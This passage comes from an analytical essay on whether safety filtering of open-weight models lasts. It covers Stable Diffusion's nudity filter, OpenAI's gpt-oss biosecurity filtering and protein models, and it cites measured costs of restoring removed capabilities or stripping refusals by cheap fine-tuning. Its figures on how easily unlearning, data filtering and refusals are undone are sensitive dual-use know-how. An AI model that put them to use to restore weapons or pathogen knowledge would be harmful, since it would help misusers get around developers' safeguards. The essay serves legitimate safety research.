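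Download rankings also suggest that few people used 2.x. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, selected the five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face in June 2024. These included the older 1.4 but no version of 2.x.

But dividing by the number of users could hide part of the filter's effect if the filter drove users away. Perhaps people who wanted sexual images left first, and others followed because the best adapters and guides were for version 1.5. The low total for 2.x would then be a result of filtering. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content. But another user they quote called it poor at "celebrities, artists, and NSFW content", and the problems with celebrities and artists came mainly from the new text encoder. The researchers accept that changes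 to the model's design or the community's preferences may have contributed.

People who gave up on 2.x could go back to 1.5, and the sexual images they made with it would count towards 1.x. So a low count for 2.x isn't evidence that the total across all models fell.

### What filtering did to the models' output

Researchers can avoid the problem of popularity by giving every version the same prompts. Two studies did this for the early versions of Stable Diffusion and measured what filtering did to those models.

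In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), Brack, Friedrich and colleagues took more than 4,700 real user prompts from a collection that is unusually likely to produce inappropriate images. They generated ten images per prompt and checked them with two classifiers. On the sexual prompts, versions 1.4 and 1.5 produced inappropriate images 29% of the time, compared with 23% for 2.0, which had a strict filter, and 22% for 2.1, which had a looser one. The researchers concluded that the filter had only a slight effect. However, one of their classifiers also flags some harmless pictures, so the proportional drop in truly sexual images may be larger than the drop in these figures.

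An average matters less to a user who keeps trying until a prompt works, and for one willing to try 25 prompts, the filter made almost no difference. Brack and colleagues also estimated how often the most productive prompt in a batch of 25 gives an inappropriate image, and got 87% for version 1.5 and 86% for both 2.0 and 2.1.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, found a larger effect. They collected 1,334 prompts from 4chan, a site where people share prompts, and earlier research, then generated ten images per prompt with each version of Stable Diffusion. Its safety checker flagged 20.9% of the images from 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL. The share fell by about 31% from 1.5 to 2.1. The filter had the most effect on blunt requests. Version 2.1 responded less to explicit sexual words, but it still drew nude women when a prompt named an artist known for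 painting them, such as Bouguereau.

Filtering did weaken the official model, as the argument requires, but only by a fifth to a third on these measures. That is too little to explain by itself why the search returned about 1,400 times as many results for 1.x as for 2.x. Image quality might explain more of the gap. A classifier can flag a nude with anatomy so badly drawn that nobody would want to post it, so the tests may understate how much worse 2.x was for people who wanted sexual images.

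The tests of official models are also a poor guide to what people get from forks. Brack and colleagues included a fork of Stable Diffusion that its maker had tuned for sexualised pictures, and it produced inappropriate images on 44% of attempts. Schneider and Hagendorff gave 50 prompts covering nudity, sex, violence and public figures to five popular models from Hugging Face and the five most downloaded from Civitai. The official Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest, with 55% of its images free of harmful content. Epic Realism, a community model from Civitai, was the least safe, at 18%.

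### What SDXL's return to high counts shows

Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI gave in to the backlash against 2.0 and trained SDXL on sexual content again. If they are right, sexual use was high without a filter, collapsed with one, and recovered when the company dropped it. But SDXL's technical report does not say whether the company filtered the data, and the researchers infer from the rise in sexual use that it didn't.

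Other sources suggest some filtering. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* states that the company removes unsafe images from the training data for versions it develops exclusively, but gives no version numbers or thresholds. In December 2023, five months after SDXL came out, the company said it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, Associated Press). The output tests fit these statements. SDXL had the lowest score of the three versions that Wu and colleagues tested, and 19 of the 21 prompts with explicit sexual words that they examined gave harmless images that only partly matched the request. They suspected a filter too, but had no access to the training details either.

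A British court case gives some of the background but does not settle the question. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith (2025) recorded that both sides agreed SDXL, like the earlier versions, had used parts of the LAION-5B collection. The model cards for 1.x and 2.x had warned of adult material in that collection, but the SDXL cards did not mention it or explain how Stability AI had trained the models.

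She also wrote in her judgment that SDXL has two text encoders, one of which is the type of CLIP encoder that the 1.x versions used and 2.x dropped. That type of encoder therefore returned in the same release as the high counts. Even if Stability AI did stop filtering, the comparison could not separate the effect of the data from that of the encoder, or from the appeal of a model that drew better pictures at a higher resolution.

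Most likely, Stability AI filtered SDXL's data to some degree and the model became a favourite for sexual content anyway. If so, SDXL is evidence against the paper's claim. Its official version was the least likely to produce sexual images, yet models built on it have the highest ratio of sexual to ordinary models on Civitai, because users thought the missing content was worth the effort of adding. A supporter of filtering could answer that the filter may have been loose and left enough nudity in the data to make restoration easy, though only Stability AI can say whether that is true.

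### Whether effort deters people

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a safeguard can reduce harm without stopping everyone. The main objection to their view, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that filtering the next model may achieve nothing because Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already in circulation. They answer mainly with evidence from digital piracy. Pirated films are always available to people who look hard enough, but research they cite found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

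The piracy comparison supports the general idea that small obstacles change behaviour, but it has two weaknesses. Somebody who can't find a pirated film can buy it legally, while somebody who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute and must either give up or keep looking. The piracy measures also made existing copies harder to find, which is more like a model hub hiding forks from its search results than a developer filtering training data.

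Most users surely won't rebuild the capability themselves. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 40.6 million images and 231,252 models on Civitai, or about 176 images per model. But users only need to find and install what somebody else has shared. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters on its site in 2024, and only a tiny fraction of these would need to be sexual to supply those users.

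Many people on 4chan don't install a model themselves. Cui and colleagues found that a small group of producers does the technical work and fulfils requests from everyone else, and that the most prolific of them made 780 of the items. A person who only posts a photograph and asks will not notice whether the model was hard to modify. Removal can still affect these requesters if it slows the producers or causes some to quit, but the producers are the people least likely to be put off by extra work.

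Difficulty seems to matter even in this community. Running the video model Wan 2.1 at home takes 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 8 for the image model SDXL, and Cui and colleagues think this helps to explain why two thirds of the material consisted of still images. They also found that 56% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research, and they attribute the change partly to easier tools. But some of the earlier research covered a site that allowed only celebrity targets, so the rise is probably smaller than it looks.

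Kamachee and colleagues also reply that early choices have lasting effects, and the long use of version 1.5 supports this. That is a strong reason to filter the first good model of its kind, but a weaker reason to filter the next one when the unfiltered original is still available.

The best argument for filtering a later model is its effect on newcomers, who have no old version on their computers and start with whatever model the program offers. If that model can't make convincing nudes, some people who would have tried it on a photograph of somebody they know will drop the idea instead of looking for a fork. No published study has measured how many, and the argument from effort depends on that number.

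The argument also assumes that programs offer the filtered model first, which they will do only if it is better than the alternatives at everything else. Version 2.x never became the default. SDXL came much closer, but the qualities that make a model a good default also make it worth modifying. Civitai users shared 186 sexual models based on 2.x and more than 19,000 based on SDXL.

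## The view that it depends on what was removed and who wants it back

Critics and supporters of removal both rely mostly on the example of sexual images, which many people want and for which anyone can find training data. A third view is that these images are a special case, and that a removal will last when few people want the capability, restoring it takes scarce data or skill, and nobody shares a restored version. On this view, users will quickly restore nudity, while knowledge of dangerous pathogens may stay gone, even if the developer filtered both equally well.

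Part of the argument is technical. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering training data can durably remove scientific knowledge, but not a general tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. A model can build an insult out of ordinary words, but it is unlikely to produce the details of a laboratory technique it has never seen. The paper contrasts its success in filtering biology text with other researchers' attempts to filter toxic text. Even after safety training, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained with it, perhaps because a model needs examples of abuse to learn to avoid it.

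The other part is economic, and concerns who pays for the restoration.

### How sharing changes the cost

Let R be the money, computing and time one person needs to restore a capability. Everyone who comes later only has to find and install that person's fork, and accept any loss of quality compared with the official model.

Imagine a model with 10,000 users, and put a dollar value on what the missing capability is worth to each of them.

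| Value to the user | Users, if the capability is popular | Users, if it is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,000 | 9,990 |
| $30 | 2,500 | 8 |
| $200 | 480 | 2 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose R is $1,000, finding the fork takes $5 worth of time, and its slightly worse output costs each user another $15.

If all users had to restore the popular capability for themselves, only the 20 who value it at $2,000 would do it. But once one of them uploads the result, leaving the official model costs $20 instead of $1,000, and 3,000 people leave. Nobody values the rare capability enough to pay R, so nobody makes a fork and all 10,000 users stay, although ten of them would use a fork if there were one.

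Raising R does little to stop users from restoring a popular capability. If R is $3,000, none of the 10,000 users would pay it alone. But the fork is worth about $151,000 to the 3,000 people who want it, after subtracting the $20 each spends on switching, so a fundraiser would need only 2% of that. Unstable Diffusion planned a crowdfunding campaign to raise this kind of money. For the rare capability, the same calculation gives $440, which would not cover even the original R.

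Some people also restore capabilities for fun or reputation. If one in 1,000 interested people would do the work unpaid, the chance of finding at least one is about 95% among 3,000 interested people and 1% among ten.

Once a fork exists, the number of people who leave depends on how easy the fork is to find and how well it works, and no longer on R. If the costs of finding the fork and of its shortcomings rise from $20 to $40 in the example, the 2,500 casual users stay with the official model and only 500 people leave. A few uploads can serve nearly everyone. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a news report on a survey by Hugging Face, states that in the site's figures for July 2026, 1.5% of model pages accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

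Restorers have to pay again to add the capability to each new release. Suppose the developer publishes a better model, still without the capability, and the improvement is worth $20 to every user. People who stay on the old fork now give up $35 in quality, so the 2,500 casual users go back to the official model unless somebody restores the new one. If the capability is popular, somebody probably will, and at a lower cost than before because the training data already exists. If the second restoration costs $400, that is about 13 cents for each of the 3,000 users, whereas a lone restorer has to pay the whole $400 each time. New releases only draw users back if they are better at everything else, which Stable Diffusion 2.0 was not.

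### Why pathogen knowledge is harder to restore

Pictures of naked people are easy to collect, and a hobbyist can see at once whether training on them worked. Practical knowledge of pathogens is harder to collect, and it is harder for a hobbyist to tell whether a model has learned it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the work a team at OpenAI did to make one of the company's open-weight models as capable as possible in biology. The team combined public question sets with internal ones, including a set on unwritten laboratory know-how that OpenAI had built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They also used another OpenAI model to plant errors in published laboratory protocols, so that the model could practise finding them. The researchers note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to put together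 some of this material. Even so, the finished model was worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

A novice also can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open-weight language model, describes a test of versions whose refusals the developers had removed. The developers asked these versions how to make weapons that somebody might try to build at home, excluding biological and nuclear weapons. The answers looked realistic, and someone without training could easily have mistaken them for working instructions, but none contained enough information to build the weapon or anything that was not already on the web. If a fork claimed to restore weapons knowledge, most people who downloaded it would likewise be unable to check the claim.

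Publishing such a fork would also bring its maker more trouble than praise, whereas people who share models that generate sexual content have a large and appreciative audience.

But not all dangerous biological information is scarce. Some AI models work with genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and their developers have often used data filtering as the safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes, and some of its dual-use capabilities improved. Nobody knows how much of the lost capability this restored, because there is no unfiltered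 Evo 2 for comparison.

*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering protein models' training data worked and was selective, but did not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning. Low demand alone does not make a removal last. Few people want these capabilities, but researchers can download viral genomes from public databases, and the models are small and cheap to train.

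### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

OpenAI's two gpt-oss language models are the most prominent test of the third view. When OpenAI released them in August 2025, it had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so users had no recent unfiltered version to keep. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

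It is unclear how much dangerous knowledge this removed. In a post about *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI points out that none of the developers that report using such filters, including OpenAI, describe how the filters work.

The available tests suggest that gpt-oss retains a good deal of biology knowledge. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability, for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the models had similar biology scores, and the researchers concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect. The comparison is weaker evidence about the weapons filter, because OpenAI may have used that filter for o4-mini too, and because most of the biology tests consist of harmless questions.

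A later test came closer to the dangerous material. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection gave 13 open-weight models, including the larger gpt-oss, 100 questions on practical laboratory work with human pathogens. All 13 scored at least 48%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, reports that a score of 31% is better than the median expert biologist's. A good score on written questions does not mean that a model could guide somebody through the work, but these scores suggest that the models do know about pathogens.

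The results make gpt-oss a weak test of whether removals last, because OpenAI may have taken out too little for anyone to miss.

### How people used and changed gpt-oss

The models were popular from the start. In an early count on Hugging Face, the smaller model had 2 million downloads on its official page and the larger one had 430,000. The other three versions in the top five were repackaged copies, with 1.46 million downloads in total. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, later reported 5.6 million and 3.2 million downloads of the official versions in one month. Lambert and Brand, who compare models with others of similar size, count the larger gpt-oss as one of two exceptional successes. It had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads they set as a target for models of its size.

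The filter did not stop people from adopting gpt-oss. Most of them use a language model for programming, writing or general questions, and would never notice that it lacked some knowledge of virology.

Several well-known forks change the model's behaviour without adding knowledge. The researcher Jack Morris turned the smaller gpt-oss back into a base model, which continues any text it receives instead of answering as an assistant. According to VentureBeat, he trained only 0.3% of the weights, on about 20,000 ordinary web documents chosen to resemble the original training data so that the model would not learn anything new. The work took four days on eight high-end graphics chips. Wu (2026) describes another fork of the smaller model, published in April 2026, as an intervention to reduce refusals. Wallace and colleagues had already shown that refusals were easy to reduce, bringing the rate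 close to zero with little loss of general ability.

None of these popular forks was meant to restore what OpenAI had filtered out. This fits the third view, but we would also expect it if the filtering had never removed the knowledge. There could also be an obscure fork that was meant to restore it. According to Wallstreetcn, 85.6% of the nearly three million models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and a fork that interests only ten people would be among them.

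People with a legitimate interest in biology also have little reason to retrain gpt-oss to restore what was removed, because they can already get good answers from unmodified open-weight models. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a biologist describes asking several models about removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered without any modification. A molecular biologist graded the best of those answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5.

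### Filtering in other language models

A better test would be a popular language model whose developer filtered out pathogen knowledge and showed that it was gone. Such models are hard to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different developer. Six mentioned selecting data for safety. IBM gave it a section, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each gave it a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences. Some of these passages describe selecting examples for later safety training, which does not remove knowledge. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the model.

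The 2026 releases are not much clearer. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances" and remove personal information, but names no filter for weapons or pathogens. Reflection filtered sexual content and personal data out of the training text for Beam, its open-weight language model, and deferred filters for individual harms until future models.

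If the third view is right, Reflection chose the wrong target. It removed sexual text, which is popular and easy to train back in, and kept pathogen knowledge, which is the better candidate for lasting removal. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test, the highest of the 13 models. Reflection relies largely on refusals to prevent misuse of that knowledge. Beam refused about 65% of SecureBio's high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among the models, but an uncensored fork could remove those refusals.

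Reflection defends the release by arguing that Beam adds little to what other open-weight models already make possible. OpenAI used a similar argument for gpt-oss. The argument may be correct for each release, but it gives no developer a reason to be the first to filter.

### The few people who do want it back

Critics can object that the third view relies on evidence about the wrong people. A pathogen filter is meant to stop a handful of dangerous users, and the indifference of millions of programmers doesn't show whether it does. Suppose one of the ten people who want the rare capability has a million dollars to spend. That person pays R, tells nobody and uploads nothing. Every public measure would then look the same as if the filter had worked. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they assumed an attacker like this, with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in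 the millions.

Reflection's own study shows how an average can hide such a person. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used the rival model Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection treated this as an outlier in a small sample and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. That is reasonable about novices in general, but for a safeguard against rare misusers, the outlier matters more than the other 19. The study had no laboratory stage, so it is unknown whether the plan would have worked.

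Defenders of the third view reply that most dangerous people can't pay R themselves and rely on forks, which wide demand produces. Thorn's findings on child sexual abuse material support this, since most offenders used forks made by hobbyists who had paid R for their own reasons. If few hobbyists want pathogen knowledge, a would-be attacker has to restore it alone. In the example, that stops nine of the ten people who want the rare capability, but not the one with a million dollars.

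Whether it is enough to stop 90% of misusers depends on the harm. It would be a great success with fake nudes, because each person who gives up spares particular victims. But a single attacker could start a pandemic, so the remaining 10% could account for most of the danger. An attacker with a million dollars and a team of specialists may not need a chatbot's help, though.

One weakness of the reply is that a dangerous capability can come back as a by-product of harmless work. Wallace and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for general science could have this effect. A university group might train gpt-oss on virology papers to help with vaccine research and publish the resulting model, which an attacker could then download. Demand for the capability therefore includes demand for anything else that the same training would restore. Filtering can add to that demand if it also removes useful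 abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, but vaccine research is closely related to the filtered material, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that filtering may affect beneficial capabilities too.

Biologists can currently meet that demand with other open-weight models, which helps keep interest in restoring gpt-oss low. If every major developer filtered out the same virology, biologists would have a reason to restore it and share the result.

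## How much it costs to restore a missing capability

If few people want a capability back, whether the removal lasts depends largely on R, the cost of restoring it once. Several research groups have measured that cost in language models and protein models. In their tests, the computing cost less than $100, and sometimes a few cents. How much the data and skill add is harder to determine.

### How researchers measure the cost

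To measure the cost of restoring a capability, researchers train two models on the same collection of text, except that they remove the material on some subject from one model's copy. They then fine-tune the filtered model on that subject, testing it periodically, until it does as well as the unfiltered one. The cost is the amount of fine-tuning this takes.

Most teams test how well each model predicts text on the subject. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose the twin gives every correct token in a set of medical papers a probability of 1/4, and the filtered model gives each 1/8. Their losses are 1.39 and 2.08, and the filtered model has recovered when its loss falls to 1.39.

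The computation and cost of fine-tuning can be estimated from the number of tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with one billion weights on 100 million tokens takes 0.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* assumes that an H100, a high-end AI chip, runs at 34% of its top speed and rents for $4 an hour. At those rates, an exaFLOP costs about $3.30, and this fine-tuning run would cost about $2.

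These figures leave out the cost of collecting the text, the failed attempts, and the time of whoever runs the training.

### Why unlearning comes undone faster

A filtered model has to learn the missing subject for the first time, unlike an unlearned model, which has already learned it once. *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning typically left a model's capabilities intact under a thin "wrapper". Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so a little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

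Researchers most often use RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) as the baseline for comparison. It trains a finished model until text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. The model then does badly on the subject, but much of what it learned about it is still in the weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the difference with a small model of 254 million weights. They trained it on English Wikipedia, which included about 137 million tokens of biology. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology to match its twin, about a tenth of the original amount. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million, both about two thirds of the original amount.

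*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that an attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested, when the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. Most changed the classifier's final decision but left the information it had used to reach that decision.

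Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that RMU, an unlearning method, gave their models a much higher loss on medical text than filtering did, but that this loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A developer who only tested the models before fine-tuning would therefore choose RMU, even though fine-tuning undoes it sooner than filtering.

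### What *Deep Ignorance* tested

*Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, trained the largest language models in these experiments. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The paper's strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of research on biological threats, which was 8–9% of all documents. In the last phase of training, a looser version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Even this two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

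The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects related to biological weapons. Models can easily score well on such tests without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the researchers set aside every question that other models could get right from the answer choices alone.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, in 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this better than any model whose safeguard was added after training. The earlier safeguards the researchers reviewed had failed within a few hundred steps.

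Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of unwanted text. This matters for open-weight models because most people who fine-tune them have no interest in the missing capability. Their fine-tuning may unintentionally restore an unlearned model's knowledge, but it does not undo filtering.

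Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. They point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little.

The researchers write that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands more at very little extra cost, so they don't claim that 10,000 steps is a high barrier. They expect good data to be the bottleneck. The collection they used for the attack has 24,453 documents, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 on their project's datasets and test questions. Truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble.

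### The $50 estimate

The protein study later estimated the cost of the computing in *Deep Ignorance*. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. A single run that adjusts all the weights would take close to ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. The six-operations rule gives a similar figure: 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens require about 13 exaFLOPs, which would cost a little over $40 on H100s.

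The estimate assumes that 305 million tokens are enough to restore the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* gives that number as the length of its longest attack and says that the models resisted "up to" that point. If full recovery takes twice as many tokens, the cost would be $100, which is not an important difference.

The estimate also assumes that the person already has suitable data, so it is compatible with the claim that data is the bottleneck. At $50 for computing and $200,000 for data, the data costs 4,000 times as much. The true ratio is uncertain, because the $200,000 also covered test questions and nobody knows how carefully a restorer would need to choose the text. But even if the data cost only 100 times as much, a defence that only makes the computing more expensive would barely change the total.

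People can share data as easily as they share forks, and anyone who has a good collection needs to spend only the $50. A developer that filters its training data creates such a collection as a by-product, because it has to find every document on the subject to delete it. *Deep Ignorance* released its models and code but not the removed documents.

### Protein models: plentiful data and a small bill

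For biological models, much of the relevant data is already public. A protein language model works with the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, much as a chatbot works with words. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

No cost of restoration is available for ESM3-open or Evo 2, the two released models whose developers filtered out virus data. The ESM3-open filter also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. Evo 2 was trained on nine trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that filtering made Evo 2 poor at predictions about viruses that infect humans, but without an unfiltered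 version for comparison, nobody can tell when Evo 2 has recovered that ability.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) avoided this problem by training matched models on filtered and unfiltered data. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and used the design of ESM-2, an existing protein model. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

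Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins at every size. It also made the two largest models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. At 3 billion weights, the correlation between those predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124. On a third test, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, precision on viral proteins fell by up to 2.8 percentage points. Results for other proteins hardly changed, though the largest models improved slightly on the third test.

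The damage grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter and by only 0.071 with one. The damage also varied by viral family, so an average can hide large gaps in what a filter removes. Retroviruses accounted for over three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences in the largest model, while for some other families filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions.

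Restoring the lost performance was cheap at every size. The study gives a price of $47–79 for the most expensive case. The other prices below are based on its computing estimates, converted at the same rates.

| Model size (weights) | Cost to restore prediction of viral sequences | Cost to restore prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
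| 150 million | about $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | about $14–15 | about $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | about $16–23 |

Training the largest model from scratch would cost about $19,000 at the same rates, so restoration takes at most 0.4% of the original computing. Someone who downloaded a restored fork would lose little of the model's other abilities. At 650 million weights, performance on non-viral proteins fell by less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed on viral ones.

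Training on harmless data also restored some of the capability, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed between a third and two thirds of its gap in predicting viral mutations, depending on the test. Rules that govern non-viral proteins also apply to viral ones, so a model can learn some of what was removed from permitted data.

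The cost of restoring a capability rises with model size, and the paper suggests that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. However, most of the last increase in the table seems to come from the extra computing needed per token, which is 4.1 times as much for the 3-billion-weight model as for the 650-million-weight one. If both needed the same number of tokens, the larger model would need 17–19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14–24. If that pattern continues and cost grows in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger, with 300 billion weights, would cost $4,700–7,900. That would deter a hobbyist, but not a company or a well-funded group.

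*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also concludes that current ways of excluding data have limits as a safeguard.

### Filtering single words

Ordinary filters keep or discard whole documents, so they let through short passages on the unwanted subject. For example, an article on hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about *E. coli*. Models learn from such passages. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

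Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. In their most thorough version, a classifier found the medical words in every document and replaced them with a blank marker, so the model trained on the article on hydroponics without the part about bacteria.

Their best-known result is a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both numbers describe how little the model has learned when training ends, not how much compute it would take to restore the capability. Asked a health question, one of the filtered models replied that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, whereas a model with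 refusal training would have declined to answer.

At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with its twin, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Restoring the capability therefore took about nine times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering, even though token filtering had slowed learning more than 200 times as much.

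### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering doesn't teach a model how to respond to the missing subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), published in November, also trained the model against the missing subject, in this case medicine. It first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, it added one step on some of the removed documents with the goal reversed, to make the medical text less likely.

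The table shows how many million medical tokens each model needed to match its unfiltered twin. The last column gives the largest model's amount as a share of its training tokens.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1 billion weights | Share of training tokens at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.0005% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.0007% |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.001% |
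| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

Suppression raised the cost of restoring the capability about 20-fold at the largest size, but from a tiny starting point. It did little damage to general abilities and somewhat more to biology, the nearest subject. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, or 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. Restoring the suppressed capability took 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of that. By the six-operations rule, this extra training takes about 40 seconds on one H100 and costs four cents, compared with a fifth of a cent without suppression.

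The tokens needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, but this is less encouraging than it looks because the training data rose ninefold. As a share of the training data, the tokens needed fell from 0.017% to 0.010%.

This also helps to explain an apparent conflict between the other studies. Rathi and Radford report that larger models need a smaller share of their training tokens to recover, while the protein study reports that they need a larger share. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the share could fall even if the number of tokens needed to recover stayed the same. The protein researchers gave every model the same amount of training data. The choice of measure doesn't explain every difference, though. After plain filtering, the number of tokens needed to recover rose with size in the smaller protein models but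 fell slightly with size in Glarou and Jaggi's language models.

Token counts from different experiments are hard to compare. Shilov and colleagues' filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology, while Glarou and Jaggi's needed 0.10 million tokens of medicine, even though it was four times the size. The choice of text is one likely reason. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but fine-tuned and tested them on medical papers. A filtered model can improve quickly on papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which its unfiltered twin wasn't specifically trained on either. It may therefore match the twin on that test with much less medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford's main test has the same weakness.

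Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical exam questions, where suppression had a smaller advantage. When they continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of the training tokens, the suppressed model still did worse than the model with document filtering alone, but no worse than the token-filtered model.

The 20-fold gain could still matter where text is scarce. Documents in the *Deep Ignorance* attack averaged about 6,200 tokens. At that length, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. The difference is trivial for medicine, which has millions of papers. But if only 50 papers describe a technique, someone restoring the capability would have to reuse them many times or write new material to reach the larger total, and it is unclear how well either would work.

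### Storing the capability in removable weights

A developer may want to offer the capability to trusted customers but leave it out of the public release. With data filtering, that means training two models. Some researchers instead confine the unwanted knowledge to a small part of a single model. The developer can then delete that part before publishing the rest.

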